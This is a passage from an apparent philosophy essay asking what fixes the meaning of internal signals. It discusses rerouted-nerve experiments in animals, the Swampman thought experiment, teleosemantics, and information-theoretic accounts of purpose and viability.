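A richer model might seem to have fewer things it could be about. For example, a programmer might build into a program the assumption that it is looking at the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns stay still, some flash on and off, and a "glider" of five live cells moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

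The program treats its input as a noisy picture of such a grid and works out which patterns are probably where. But the programmer has connected it to a webcam in an ordinary room. When a fly crosses the picture, the program enters the state it would enter for a glider. When a router light blinks, the program records a flashing pattern. It can correct some mistakes, such as putting a glider in the wrong place, but it can never detect that there are no gliders, because every possibility it can evaluate is a possible history of the Game of Life. When the fly puts the program into the glider state, what is that state about?

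For the reasons McDermott gave, labelling the state GLIDER wouldn't settle whether the program is making a false claim about a glider or a poor prediction about a fly. Crutchfield and Jurgens could say exactly what the state leads the program to expect from the webcam. (If the program made no allowance for noise, almost every picture would be forbidden, and nearly all its input would be meaningless.) But those expectations wouldn't settle the question either.

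### Functional role

Functional-role theories are attempts to answer this using everything that now causes a state and everything the state causes. For example, a state means "and" if accepting two claims puts someone in that state, and being in it leads her to accept each claim separately. For the program, the role would include the webcam as well as the rules of the game. This helps with Newman's objection, because the program's state is causally connected to the fly but not to the brick or the spoon.

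But the two halves of the state's role now suggest different meanings. Small things moving diagonally cause it, which suggests that it means "small moving thing". It leads the program to expect the movements and collisions of a glider, which suggests that it means "glider". Nothing in the room fits both halves, so a functional-role theorist has to say which matters more. (The choice also matters for animals whose nerves surgeons have rerouted, since their signals have new causes.)

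Functional-role theories also have trouble with regular mistakes. If a unit in B1 occasionally comes on by chance, we can call that an error because it is a rare exception to how the unit behaves. But suppose a girl always forgets to carry the 1 when she adds. Her habit is part of the role of her "plus" state. If the whole role fixes the meaning, she is correctly doing some other calculation rather than adding badly. A theorist could leave out the habit because it is a mistake, but the theory was supposed to explain what makes it a mistake. The thermostat's response to matches raises the same problem.

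Another difficulty is that no two people have brains with exactly the same connections, so the whole role of a state will differ at least slightly from person to person. If any difference in role changes the meaning, no two people ever mean exactly the same thing. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi accept a similar result for their own theory. They say that even identical patterns of activity would differ in meaning between people, and that we can communicate meaning only approximately.

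### Structural resemblance

Distances between points on a city map correspond to distances between places in the city, even though the map doesn't look much like the city. Structural-resemblance theories hold that internal states can represent things in the same way. In a rat's brain, for example, states that stand for neighbouring places might be more strongly connected than states that stand for distant ones. To avoid Newman's objection, defenders usually add that the system must use the resemblance. This requirement excludes the brick and the spoon, because no system uses them to find its way around.

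Resemblance comes in degrees, which helps explain error. A map with two streets in the wrong order is slightly wrong, and one with the river on the wrong side of the city is worse. Judging a signal by how closely it resembles its object seems to describe many mistakes better than simply calling the signal true or false.

A map can be wrong only about the place it is supposed to show. An accurate map of Oxford is not a bad map of Paris, because it isn't supposed to show Paris. If a map were about whatever place it resembled most, an error in it would only make it a better map of somewhere else. So something other than resemblance must determine which place a map is about.

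Present use could supply the target. A tourist who tries to find her way around Paris with the map of Oxford is treating it as a map of Paris, and it misleads her. Similarly, the webcam could make the room the program's target, while the rules of the game determine what the program represents the room as containing. The state that the fly caused would then mean something like "there's a glider there", which would be false. If someone pointed the webcam at a screen showing the Game of Life, the same state could be true.

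This is the best answer present structure seems to offer, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on how the program came to exist. But suppose another engineer wants to track flies with a very cheap computer. She finds that the rules of the Game of Life predict their movements just well enough, so she writes exactly the same program and connects it to the same kind of webcam. When a fly crosses the picture, her program enters the same state, but it would be odd to say that it has mistaken the fly for a glider, since she built it to find flies and it has found one.

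## What happens when signals are rerouted?

Biologists have rerouted nerve signals in animals, much as one can easily connect a program to a different camera. They changed what causes a signal, or which part of the brain receives it, and then watched what the animal did. Some animals kept responding in the old way, while others came to use the signals in a new way.

### Frogs with rotated eyes

In the 1940s, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs, newts and fish by 180 degrees. In some of them he also cut the optic nerve, which grows back in these animals. Biologists at the time tended to think that growing nerves spread out unselectively and that one nerve could take over another's function.

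Sperry's frogs could see after the operation, but they aimed in the wrong direction. If a fly was above and in front of a frog, the frog struck below and behind. Each nerve fibre had grown back to its old place in the optic tectum, a part of the brain that guides such movements. A patch of retina that had received light from below and behind now received it from above and in front, but the tectum still used signals from that patch to aim below and behind.

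According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, the inverted vision lasted indefinitely and training did not correct it. But *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* reports that frogs can eventually correct the wiring and their aim, which Sperry didn't realise. Tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus* can also realign the connections for binocular vision after an eye is rotated.

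Amphibians can sometimes use an eye in a new place. *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* describes experiments in which researchers blinded tadpoles, grafted an eye far back on the body, and gave some of them a drug that makes the graft's nerves grow. They placed each tadpole above a rotating pattern. Of the tadpoles given the drug, 57% followed the pattern, compared with 32% of those with untreated grafts, 38% of blinded tadpoles without a graft, and 80% of normal tadpoles. No tadpole's ancestors had an eye there, so selection can't have prepared the brain for signals from that place.

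Moved eyes often fail to work at all. Sperry also transplanted whole eyes, and *Allogeneic whole-eye transplantation* reports that visual responses returned in only 2 of 30 tadpoles and 12 of 21 adult newts.

### Mice with altered taste cells

Sweet and bitter substances act on different cells in a mouse's tongue because the cells have different receptors, the molecules that react to chemicals in food. *Taste Perception* describes two theories of how these cells signal taste. In the labelled-line theory, sweet-sensitive cells connect to nerve fibres that carry only sweetness, so activating that pathway should be enough to produce the mouse's usual behaviour towards sweet food. In the cross-fibre theory, a taste corresponds to a pattern of activity across many cells.

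In 2003 Charles Zuker, Nicholas Ryba and their colleagues gave the sweet-taste cells of some mice a receptor for spiradoline, a synthetic opioid that mice normally can't taste, and these mice were strongly attracted to the drug. In 2005 they put the same kind of receptor in the bitter-taste cells of other mice, which avoided spiradoline.

The 2005 experiments also used a human receptor for a chemical that people find bitter but normal mice hardly notice. Mice with this receptor in their bitter cells avoided the chemical, while mice with it in their sweet cells drank it eagerly. (Each result was an average over eight mice.) The chemical and the receptor were the same in both groups, so the difference in behaviour came from the cells and their connections to the brain.

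The mice didn't need to learn these connections by tasting things. The researchers bred mice whose bitter cells could not send signals, and gave some of them a genetic switch that restored the cells in adulthood. Once the switch was on, these mice avoided bitter substances normally, although they had never tasted bitterness before.

*Neuroscience of taste* reports that another group, Lee and colleagues, rewired mice so that bitter cells connected to the fibres that normally carry sweet signals, and sweet cells to the fibres that normally carry bitter signals. The mice reportedly preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones.

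These results seem to favour labelled lines, but *The neural processing of taste* treats that theory as plausible rather than established. Recordings show that a single taste cell can respond to more than one kind of taste. The cross-fibre theory could also explain the results if a chemical that activates all the sweet cells produces the same pattern as sugar. On either theory, the mouse's brain responds to the signal as it would to sweetness.

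### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with immature brains, which makes a more drastic change possible. In the surgery that *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes, researchers destroy one of the places where fibres from the eye normally end. They also cut the fibres that carry signals about sound to the auditory thalamus, a relay on the way to auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the relay, so auditory cortex receives signals about light.

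Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested ferrets that had this rewiring on only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The researchers trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side detected a light and right when they heard a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went left, whereas they would have gone right if they had taken the signal for a sound.

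Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report results that rule out the possibility that the ferrets were using some remaining part of the normal visual pathway. Destroying the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced responses to light and left responses to sound intact. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from finer ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal. Other researchers found that hamsters could use similar rerouted pathways to guide their behaviour.

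The new input also changed the cortex itself. In normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells tend to respond to lines at similar angles. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same kind of grouping in rewired auditory cortex, though less regular. The Pallas lab later found that the rewired cortex handles sound less well.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that auditory cortex acquired a new ability. A ferret can detect a light without using cells that respond to lines at particular angles, and auditory cortex already detected signals when it received sound. They think most supposed takeovers in the brain involve strengthening what was already there. In one study, a stroke destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that mainly served one whisker. No new cells began responding to that whisker. Some neighbouring cells had responded to it before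 the stroke, and their responses grew stronger only when researchers plucked the other whiskers.

This is a good objection to the idea that cortex can learn to compute anything, but it doesn't change the finding that the ferrets went left. A signal's meaning can change even if the computation doesn't, just as the same adding machine can total apples or dollars.

### Touch in place of sight

A signal can also get a new cause without surgery. From the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a camera connected to a grid of vibrators or electrodes on the back or thigh. Hurley and Noë write in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* that people at first felt only a pattern on the skin. After practice, sometimes only a few minutes, they reported objects at a distance, some partly hidden behind others. The signals still travelled from the skin to the touch area of the cortex.

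This happened only when people controlled the camera themselves. If it stayed still, or somebody else moved it, they still felt only the pattern on their skin. Richard Held found a similar effect with goggles that made lines look tilted or curved. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes how some people walked while wearing the goggles, and others wore them while an experimenter pushed them along the same route in a wheelchair or cart. Those who walked learned to compensate, and after taking the goggles off they made errors of the same size in the opposite direction. The effect was much smaller in those who rode.

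James Taylor described a more dramatic case in 1962. A man trained for a long time in goggles that swapped left and right. After many bicycle rides, buildings on his left appeared on his left again, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed. After he practised reading, the writing looked normal too. Taylor concluded that the man's vision had adapted.

Charles Harris argued instead that vision stays reversed and the felt position of the body changes to match it, so the right hand starts to feel as if it is on the left. The reversed scene then comes to seem normal through familiarity, as mirror writing does.

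Hurley and Noë favour Taylor. They point out that someone whose right hand merely looked and felt as if it were on the left might put a wedding ring on the wrong hand. Harris needs the second change, in what seems normal, to prevent such blunders. Hurley and Noë argue that the two changes would then cancel out and leave the same experience that Taylor described. This follows only if experience depends on practical skill, which is their own theory, and they admit that it would be hard to check. Both accounts fit the man's successful behaviour, so we can't tell from his bicycle rides whether his visual signals or his signals about the position of his body acquired a new meaning.

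### Why do some signals keep their old role?

Hurley and Noë describe two possible results when an area of cortex receives input from a new source. The area "dominates" if activity there still produces the same kind of experience as before, and "defers" if the experience changes to suit the new input. They were interested in conscious experience, but the question of whether an area dominates or defers also applies to meaning.

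Dominance occurs in some amputees. Signals from the face spread into the brain area that used to receive signals from the missing arm, and a touch on the face then also feels like a touch on the arm. Deference occurs in people who have been blind from an early age, whose visual cortex is active when they read Braille. When researchers briefly disrupted it with a magnetic pulse, the readers made mistakes and reported missing or extra dots. The same pulse did not affect touch in sighted people.

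Age might explain the difference, since a young brain is easier to change. One study found activity in the visual cortex of eight blind Braille readers, four of them blind from birth and four who lost their sight at an average age of about eight. Other researchers found no such activity in people who went blind at 14 or later. Hurley and Noë accept that age may matter, but they want to know why.

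Hurley and Noë answer that each sense has its own pattern of changes when we move. As we walk towards an object, it fills more of our view, and any sound it makes gets louder. An area of cortex should defer if rerouting gives its signals a new pattern of this kind and the animal can explore and learn the pattern. This explains why Bach-y-Rita's volunteers had to control the camera. In the usual test with amputees, an experimenter strokes the person's face. If the amputee stroked it herself while watching in a mirror, Hurley and Noë would therefore expect the feeling in the missing arm to give way to an ordinary feeling in the face.

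Sperry's frogs are a problem for this account because they moved around freely and had evidence of an error whenever they missed a fly, yet they didn't adapt. Hurley and Noë can say that the frogs were unable to learn the new pattern, but that doesn't explain why ferrets could. The difference probably depends partly on how much the receiving part of the brain can still change. Natural selection may also have made animals rely less on learning where mistakes are dangerous. A mouse that had to learn from experience that bitter things are often poisonous might die the first time it ate one.

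### What would each theory say about the frog and the mouse?

All these experiments show how an animal uses a signal. We also need a theory of meaning to say what the signal means, and each of the main theories can describe the results. Suppose a fly is above and in front of Sperry's frog, so the frog strikes below and behind. Suppose also that a mouse whose sweet cells have the human receptor is drinking the bitter chemical.

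| What fixes the meaning | The frog's signal | The mouse's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | "Prey below and behind" (false) | "Sugar" or "nourishing food" (false) |
| Learning | No learned meaning yet | No learned meaning yet |
| What now causes the signal | "Prey above and in front" (true) | "Sugar or the bitter chemical" (true) |
| What the signal now leads to | "Prey below and behind" (false) | "Good to drink" (unclear) |

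An evolutionary theorist can appeal to the frog's ancestors, whose eyes were the right way up. When this signal helped them to catch something, the prey was below and behind. Millikan and Neander disagree about whether the signal is about food or a small dark thing, but they can agree about the direction. They differ more over the mouse. On Neander's theory, its signal means something like "sugar", so it is false. On Millikan's, it means something like "nourishing food", so it is false only if the chemical doesn't nourish mice. (The researchers who installed the receptor might say that it is correctly detecting the chemical, but that is their purpose and not the mouse's.)

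A learning theorist can explain less here, because neither animal learned its response. She could accept that evolution fixes the meaning in both cases, or adopt Shea's view that a habit that has kept an animal alive can also have a function. On Shea's view, a frog that had fed itself for a year before the operation would have a false signal afterwards, for much the same reason as on the evolutionary theory. If the frog later corrected its aim, or the mouse drank the chemical, fell ill and learned to avoid it, the signals could acquire new meanings. The learning theory works better for the ferrets and Bach-y-Rita's volunteers, whose brains had time to adjust to the new input.

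If meaning depends on present structure, the frog raises the same problem as the program that expected the Game of Life. The causes of its signal suggest one meaning and the effects suggest another. The structural-resemblance theory seems more promising, since the tectum contains a kind of map of the frog's surroundings, which the frog uses to aim. But rotating the eye doesn't change the distances between points on this map, so the map resembles the surroundings as well as it did before, even though it and the tongue are no longer aligned.

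A surgeon could restore the agreement between the frog's eye and its tongue by turning the eye back or, in principle, by reconnecting the nerves so that the tongue went the other way. We call the eye's signals wrong because we know that Sperry turned the eye. Someone who found the frog in a pond without knowing its past would see that it kept missing flies, but might not be able to tell whether its signals were false or its tongue was responding incorrectly to true signals.

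## Can a purpose be found in a system as it is now, without its history?

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature that, unlike Sperry's frog, had no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

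Suppose Swampman's first words are "This swamp smells terrible". Most people would say that he is thinking about the swamp, and that his heart is supposed to pump blood. Teleosemantics seems to imply that neither is true, because Swampman has no ancestors and so no selected-effect functions. Davidson also denied that Swampman had thoughts, but his reason was that Swampman has no personal history. For example, Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them.

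### Is Swampman a problem for teleosemantics?

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, accepts that Swampman doesn't think. In her view, his organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Nothing settles whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

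Millikan gives two arguments that this dispute is about more than the word "thinking". The first is about science. Frogs are alike because they inherited their genes from common ancestors and faced similar selection, so a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one. People are alike for similar reasons. Swampman is like Davidson because they have the same inner make-up, but Swampman has no shared history with the rest of us. We can infer that he salivates only because we stipulated that he is a copy of a man who does. Millikan concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to him.

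Millikan's other argument is about what Swampman's thoughts could refer to. One of them might be said to be about Davidson's wife because she would trigger it, but her sister Elise might trigger it too, if he saw Elise in the garden. To call that a mistake, we need to say which of the countless situations he could be in are the ones that count. He could have lost his glasses, the wife could be wearing a disguise, or he could be in a laboratory full of illusions. We could rule out such cases by counting only normal conditions, but Millikan argues that what is normal for someone's perception depends on what that person has learned. She can tell a beech from an elm at some distance because experience trained her to. Swampman has had no training, so on her view no conditions are normal for him.

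The argument about reference is the better of the two. The argument about science shows at most that Swampman isn't human. If he had chest pains, a cardiologist would treat him the same way she would treat Davidson, and it is hard to believe she would be wrong to say his heart was failing.

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau explains why he stopped simply accepting that Swampman would have no meaningful states. He used to say that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau first thought that swamp people might still be conscious. But cows are presumably conscious too, and most people think it is acceptable to eat them. Killing a person seems worse because people make plans and form relationships, and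 a creature without meaningful states could do neither.

Papineau's new reply compares teleosemantics with the theory that water is H₂O. We ordinarily pick out water by its role, as the clear, tasteless liquid that we can drink, and chemists discovered that H₂O plays this role in the actual world. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert would drink another liquid that played this role, but that is no evidence against the chemists' theory. Similarly, Papineau says, states with a history of selection play the role of beliefs and desires in the actual world. We care morally about the role, so eating Swampman would be wrong. A defender of teleosemantics can even accept that Swampman has beliefs, since "belief" might refer to whatever plays the role in the imagined case. Papineau accepts that teleosemantics would be false if there were plenty of real swamp people.

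Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks this reply fails and offers a similar objection that doesn't need a fictitious creature. Real cases can raise a similar worry. For example, the first frog born with a useful new detector has no ancestors whose detectors explain why it has one, yet the detector may help it catch flies from the start.

The comparison with water has another weakness. Being H₂O explains how water behaves, but a history of selection doesn't reveal anything about the physical make-up that enables a heart to pump. Papineau admits this, but replies that history is still useful when our knowledge is patchy, just as it helps to know that someone built a spinning wheel as a bicycle. He also says that if we knew everything the wheel could do, we would learn nothing more about that from its history. On this account, history seems to be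 good evidence about how a thing works, but teleosemantics needs more than that.

Another reply is that Swampman will soon have a history. Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), suggests that Swampman's brain will start to improve the match between his thoughts and the world as soon as he looks around. If he reaches for a branch, misses and corrects his aim, Garson and Papineau could say that the surviving connections in his brain have acquired functions. Millikan would find this harder to accept, because she thinks learned functions come from mechanisms that evolved. But Swampman complained about the smell before he had learned anything. It would be strange if his words meant nothing at noon and something at one o'clock, when he was responding to the same smell in the same way. If they did mean something at noon, any purpose behind them must have come from Swampman as he was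 at that moment.

A purpose found in a system as it is now would have to determine what a part is supposed to do, not just what it tends to do, or the part could never be in error. "Supposed to" needn't have any moral force here. For example, the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus is supposed to get the virus into cells, even though nobody wants that to happen.

### Looking optimised

Demski distinguishes two ways a thing can be optimised. It is historically optimised if some process, such as natural selection or a person's work, shaped it to do well by some standard. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features by assuming it does well by that standard, wherever it came from. For example, we can predict many of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming she wants to win. We can also predict a great deal about Swampman by assuming that his organs are good at keeping a man alive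 and that his beliefs match his surroundings.

This allows for some error. If the grandmaster plays forty strong moves and then gives away her queen, the best explanation of the game is still that she wants to win, and by that standard her last move was a mistake.

The drawback is that accidents can be meaningful. The universe contains so much drifting gas that some of it will, at some point, form the shape "1+1=2". If structure is enough for meaning, that shape is a true sentence. We predict gas much better in general by assuming that it moves at random, but Demski doubts that this rules out the message, because we need to be able to consider things individually, and the hypothesis of a meaningful message predicts this patch of gas at this moment very well. He isn't certain, since perhaps we should always consider a thing in its context, and he regards the choice between the two kinds of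 optimisation as largely up to us.

James Diacoumis, whose comment on an earlier post prompted the essay, suggests a way to avoid this problem. He would require a producer and a consumer, as teleosemantics does, but neither would need a history. No mechanism produced the gas's shape as a signal and none uses it, whereas Swampman's eyes produce signals that guide his legs. This handles the gas well, but Diacoumis admits that a signal may have several possible consumers, and that history usually helps to choose between them. A consumer also needs something it is supposed to achieve. Natural selection supplied that for the vervet monkeys, but something else must supply it for a system without a history.

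### Purpose as a short description

John Wentworth proposes a more exact version of structural optimisation in the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, the one that discusses the hammer and the doorstop. Suppose we want to write the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of some object. Sometimes that program will have the form

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

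which means "find the x that scores highest on this objective, among those that meet these constraints". If a program of this form is much shorter than any other kind, Wentworth says, the object is well modelled as something optimised for that objective.

Steve Petersen, the dialogue's "Steve", proposed a test case in which he spends decades travelling the world to collect pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. He asked whether the pieces are supposed to fit together. Wentworth answered that they have no such purpose while scattered around the world, but that the pile has it once Petersen has gathered them. Petersen then asked about the same pile washed up by chance, and about pieces lying further and further apart. Wentworth replied that the chance pile has the purpose too, and that the purpose fades as the pieces spread out.

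For example, suppose the world contains a million pieces of driftwood and the sphere needs 20. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 pieces from a million, so listing the members of one set takes about 338 bits. Suppose a program for "the 20 pieces that make the best sphere" takes only 100 bits. For a neat pile, describing it by the objective then takes 238 fewer bits than listing its pieces. If other driftwood lies among the pieces, the program must also specify which pieces on the beach belong to the sphere, and the extra bits cancel the saving.

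| Pieces on the beach | Bits needed to pick out the 20 | Bits the objective saves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 238 |
| 40 | 37 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 138 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 271 | None |

Wentworth's other example is a neural network trained to play Go. Suppose it has a million weights of 16 bits each, so that listing them takes 16 million bits. Suppose also that only one in 2³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings of the weights plays as well as this one does. If we first describe the layout of the network and the goal of winning at Go, it takes only 13 million more bits to say which of the good settings this is. The rules of Go are short, so we save almost three million bits. The remaining 13 million look random because the weights started from random values. (Training rarely finds the very best setting, so Wentworth suggests that the program should ask for something near the top of the scale and not for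 the maximum.)

Petersen raised several difficulties. A rock is also easier to describe as a single object than as a collection of unrelated grains, but it has no purpose. Wentworth can answer that the rock's description contains no objective. But someone who knew the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe could in principle derive the rock, the driftwood and the people on the beach without mentioning purposes. Physicists can even express the laws as an optimisation, because many systems follow the path that minimises a quantity called action, and by that standard everything has a purpose.

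Wentworth replied that we should count only the bits by which an objective shortens a description, given what we already know. We already know physics, so minimising action saves nothing. We don't know the positions of all the atoms in a heart, so "pumps blood well" saves a lot. Petersen worried that functions would then depend on who was describing the thing. Ramana Kumar, the third speaker, was happy with this. We choose the starting point, but given that choice, which patterns shorten a description is an objective matter. Dennett, who doubts that there are deep facts about function, would presumably be happy with it too.

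If finding a purpose relies on background knowledge, Swampman's heart would, oddly, have a purpose for a stranger but not for Davidson's doctor. The doctor knows Davidson's anatomy and can describe Swampman most briefly as a copy of Davidson, and that description needs no objective.

Petersen also asked whether the proposal explains why a heart is supposed to pump. The proposal does better on this question than the view that a part's function is whatever it is now disposed to do. A heart that has stopped still has chambers and valves, and "pumps blood well" is still the shortest way to describe their arrangement. The description would include a leaking valve as an exception.

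But an exception to a short description isn't always a failure. The shortest description of a stone might be "a sphere with a dent", but the stone hasn't failed to be a sphere. Regular mistakes are a bigger problem, as they were for functional-role theories. "Adds each column and ignores carrying" is a simpler rule than ordinary addition, and it fits every answer from the girl who always forgets to carry the 1, so on Wentworth's proposal she makes no mistake. Kumar suggested that things which work for something we care about are supposed to keep working. Her answers would then count as mistakes again, but only by relying on what people care about.

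### Information that a system needs in order to last

Perhaps the standard can come from what the system needs, if it can't come from what people care about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define meaningful information as the part of a system's correlation with its environment that the system needs to keep existing. They reject teleosemantics for their purposes because they want a definition that doesn't depend on where the system came from.

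They first need a measure of how well a system is managing to exist, which they call viability. Their main choice is the negative of entropy,

V = Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at some later time. V is zero if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as the probability spreads over more states. The reason for this choice is that very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A system whose state could be almost anything is therefore almost certainly dead.

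They then scramble the correlation between system and environment and see whether viability falls. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last just as long. So would hurricanes, if each were moved to another patch of warm ocean. But if we moved birds that had stored food to random parts of a forest, they wouldn't find their food, and more of them would die. The birds' memories therefore contain meaningful information.

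Kolchinsky and Wolpert find out which information matters by scrambling only some of it at a time. Suppose food is equally likely to be on a creature's left or right, and a nearby stone is equally likely to be wet or dry. The creature's internal state records both facts correctly, so it has two bits of information about its surroundings. The creature goes to the side where its internal state indicates the food is. If it eats, it ends up in a single healthy state; otherwise, it dies and ends up in one of 1,024 equally likely states of decay.

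| What the state still tracks | Information kept | Chance of eating | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and stone | 2 bits | 100% | 0 |
| Food only | 1 bit | 100% | 0 |
| Stone only | 1 bit | 50% | −6 |
| Neither | 0 bits | 50% | −6 |

The entropy is 6 bits when the creature eats half the time, because there is 1 bit for whether it lives, plus 10 bits of uncertainty about its state of decay in the half of cases where it dies. We can scramble the information about the stone without making the creature less likely to survive, so only one of the two bits is meaningful. The state that records "food on the left, stone wet" means only that there is food on the left.

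In a simulation by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food was in one of five places in a line, and a simulated creature started in the middle. It knew exactly where the food was, which is 2.32 bits of information. But it could eat food up to one place away, so it didn't need to distinguish between the three middle places, and only 1.37 of those bits were meaningful.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation occurs when information makes a system less viable. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. If our creature always went to the wrong side, it would always die, and its viability would be −10. Scrambling its information would raise this to −6. Sperry's frog is probably a similar case, since it might catch more flies by striking at random. So an observer could tell that something was wrong with the frog without knowing that Sperry had turned its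 eye.

But when the creature goes the wrong way, its internal state still matches the food perfectly. The creature is harmed by how it uses that state, so this isn't quite what we mean by a false signal. Suppose instead that the creature goes where its state points, but the state is wrong one time in ten. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, a state's meaning is a set of probabilities, so the state for "left" would mean that food is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1. When the food is on the right, something improbable has happened, but the state isn't false. It is much like a thermostat signal that means "warm room or nearby match".

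The choice of viability also needs defending. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses it, along with the timescale and the boundary between system and environment. They point out that a system usually has to exist to achieve anything else, and they hope scientists can eventually derive the measure from the system's own behaviour. The choice of boundary can change whether a signal counts as harmful or useful. A honeybee that stings a bear to protect its hive usually dies, so the signal that made it sting is harmful if the system is the bee and useful if the system is the colony.

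Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves across a flat area at constant speed. The forager turns towards food it detects within a distance R and collects any food that comes within a shorter distance r. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime. To scramble its information, they added random errors to the direction it turned, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

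Small errors hardly mattered, but beyond a certain point the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply because it began to miss the food. If the forager heads for food at distance R but is off by an angle θ, it passes the food at a distance of R sin θ, and it misses if this is more than r. If r is half of R, the forager can be off by up to 30° in either direction. This 60° range is a sixth of a full circle, so the forager needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about the direction of the food. More precision only makes its path slightly shorter. The threshold was the same at all six speeds that Sowinski and colleagues tried, and when the forager searched in other ways, such as wandering at random.

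This result suggests a better account of error than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's. A direction signal works if it is accurate to within 30°, so we could call a less accurate signal false. Papineau similarly holds that a signal such as the eagle call means the condition that makes the response to it succeed, but he measures success by past selection, whereas the measure here is survival. On this account, the signal is supposed to be accurate only if the forager is supposed to survive. That is hard to accept for a simulated forager, because Sowinski and colleagues could equally have recorded how quickly it died.

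### Parts that keep the whole going

Some philosophers think that a living thing supplies this standard. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio argue that a part's function is its contribution to a system that maintains itself. Swampman's heart pumps blood to the rest of his body, which in turn keeps the heart alive, so his heart has a function from the moment he appears. If it stops, it is failing, because his other organs still depend on it. This develops Petersen's idea that an animal's heart has a function "for itself".

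Winning (2020) objects in *Internal perspectivalism* that we can describe a self-maintaining system at several levels of generality, and that the functions we find depend on the level we choose. For example, Swampman's body fat does nothing to keep him alive this week, but it would keep him alive through a month without food. Whether storing energy is one of its functions depends on whether we describe him as surviving this week or as surviving shortages. Moreno and Mossio accept that functions are relative to a description, but Winning thinks this makes functions less interesting.

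He argues that history doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose some mice evolved to hear a certain kind of hawk, and a mutation then makes some of the hawks almost silent at the pitch the mice hear. When a mouse fails to hear one of these hawks, its hearing is malfunctioning if selection favoured it for detecting hawks, but not if selection favoured it for detecting noisy hawks. The evolutionary history fits both descriptions, so it doesn't settle whether the hearing is malfunctioning.

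Self-maintenance also occurs in systems that don't seem to have functions. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but a flame that goes out in a draught hasn't malfunctioned. Winning's own proposal might explain how a flame differs from a living cell. He thinks a system has a standard for its parts if it enforces one, which it can do without having a mind. A cell can detect badly folded proteins and break them down, whereas a flame doesn't enforce any standard on its parts. The cell responds to some differences between proteins and ignores others, so the cell itself determines how general the standard is.

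Petersen recalled a lecture by the philosopher Peter Railton that seems to point the other way. As Petersen remembered it, Railton argued that a rule nobody can break isn't a norm. His example was the old Windows solitaire game, in which a card that the player moves illegally snaps back to its place. But a cell's parts can fail to meet its standard, because a protein can fold badly before the cell destroys it.

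Winning's view is harder to apply when the enforcement itself goes wrong. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. If the standard is whatever the body enforces, those healthy cells failed to meet it. Winning could reply that the body also regulates its blood sugar, and that the immune attack violates that standard. But then the body has two conflicting standards, and the natural way to choose between them is to ask which one keeps the person alive.

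Survival may be a sufficient standard for judging many of Swampman's signals. If he mistakes an alligator for a log and sits on it, his error is easy to identify because it endangers him. But survival doesn't provide a standard for his thoughts about Davidson's wife, Elise. If he sees her in the garden and takes her for her sister, he will live just as long, and nothing in his body will correct him. A man with a history would be wrong because he had married Elise and not her sister, but Swampman has never met either of them.

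## Is any way of grouping things better than another if no purpose is given?

Someone could group a thermostat's records by how fast the temperature rose, by hour, or by day of the week. Grouping by speed seems best only because somebody wants a warm room. If nobody wanted anything, would there still be a reason to prefer one grouping to another? We can ask this without deciding what any signal means.

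### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that seems to show that no way of grouping things is better than another if no purpose is given. He named it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story of a young swan that grows up among ducklings.

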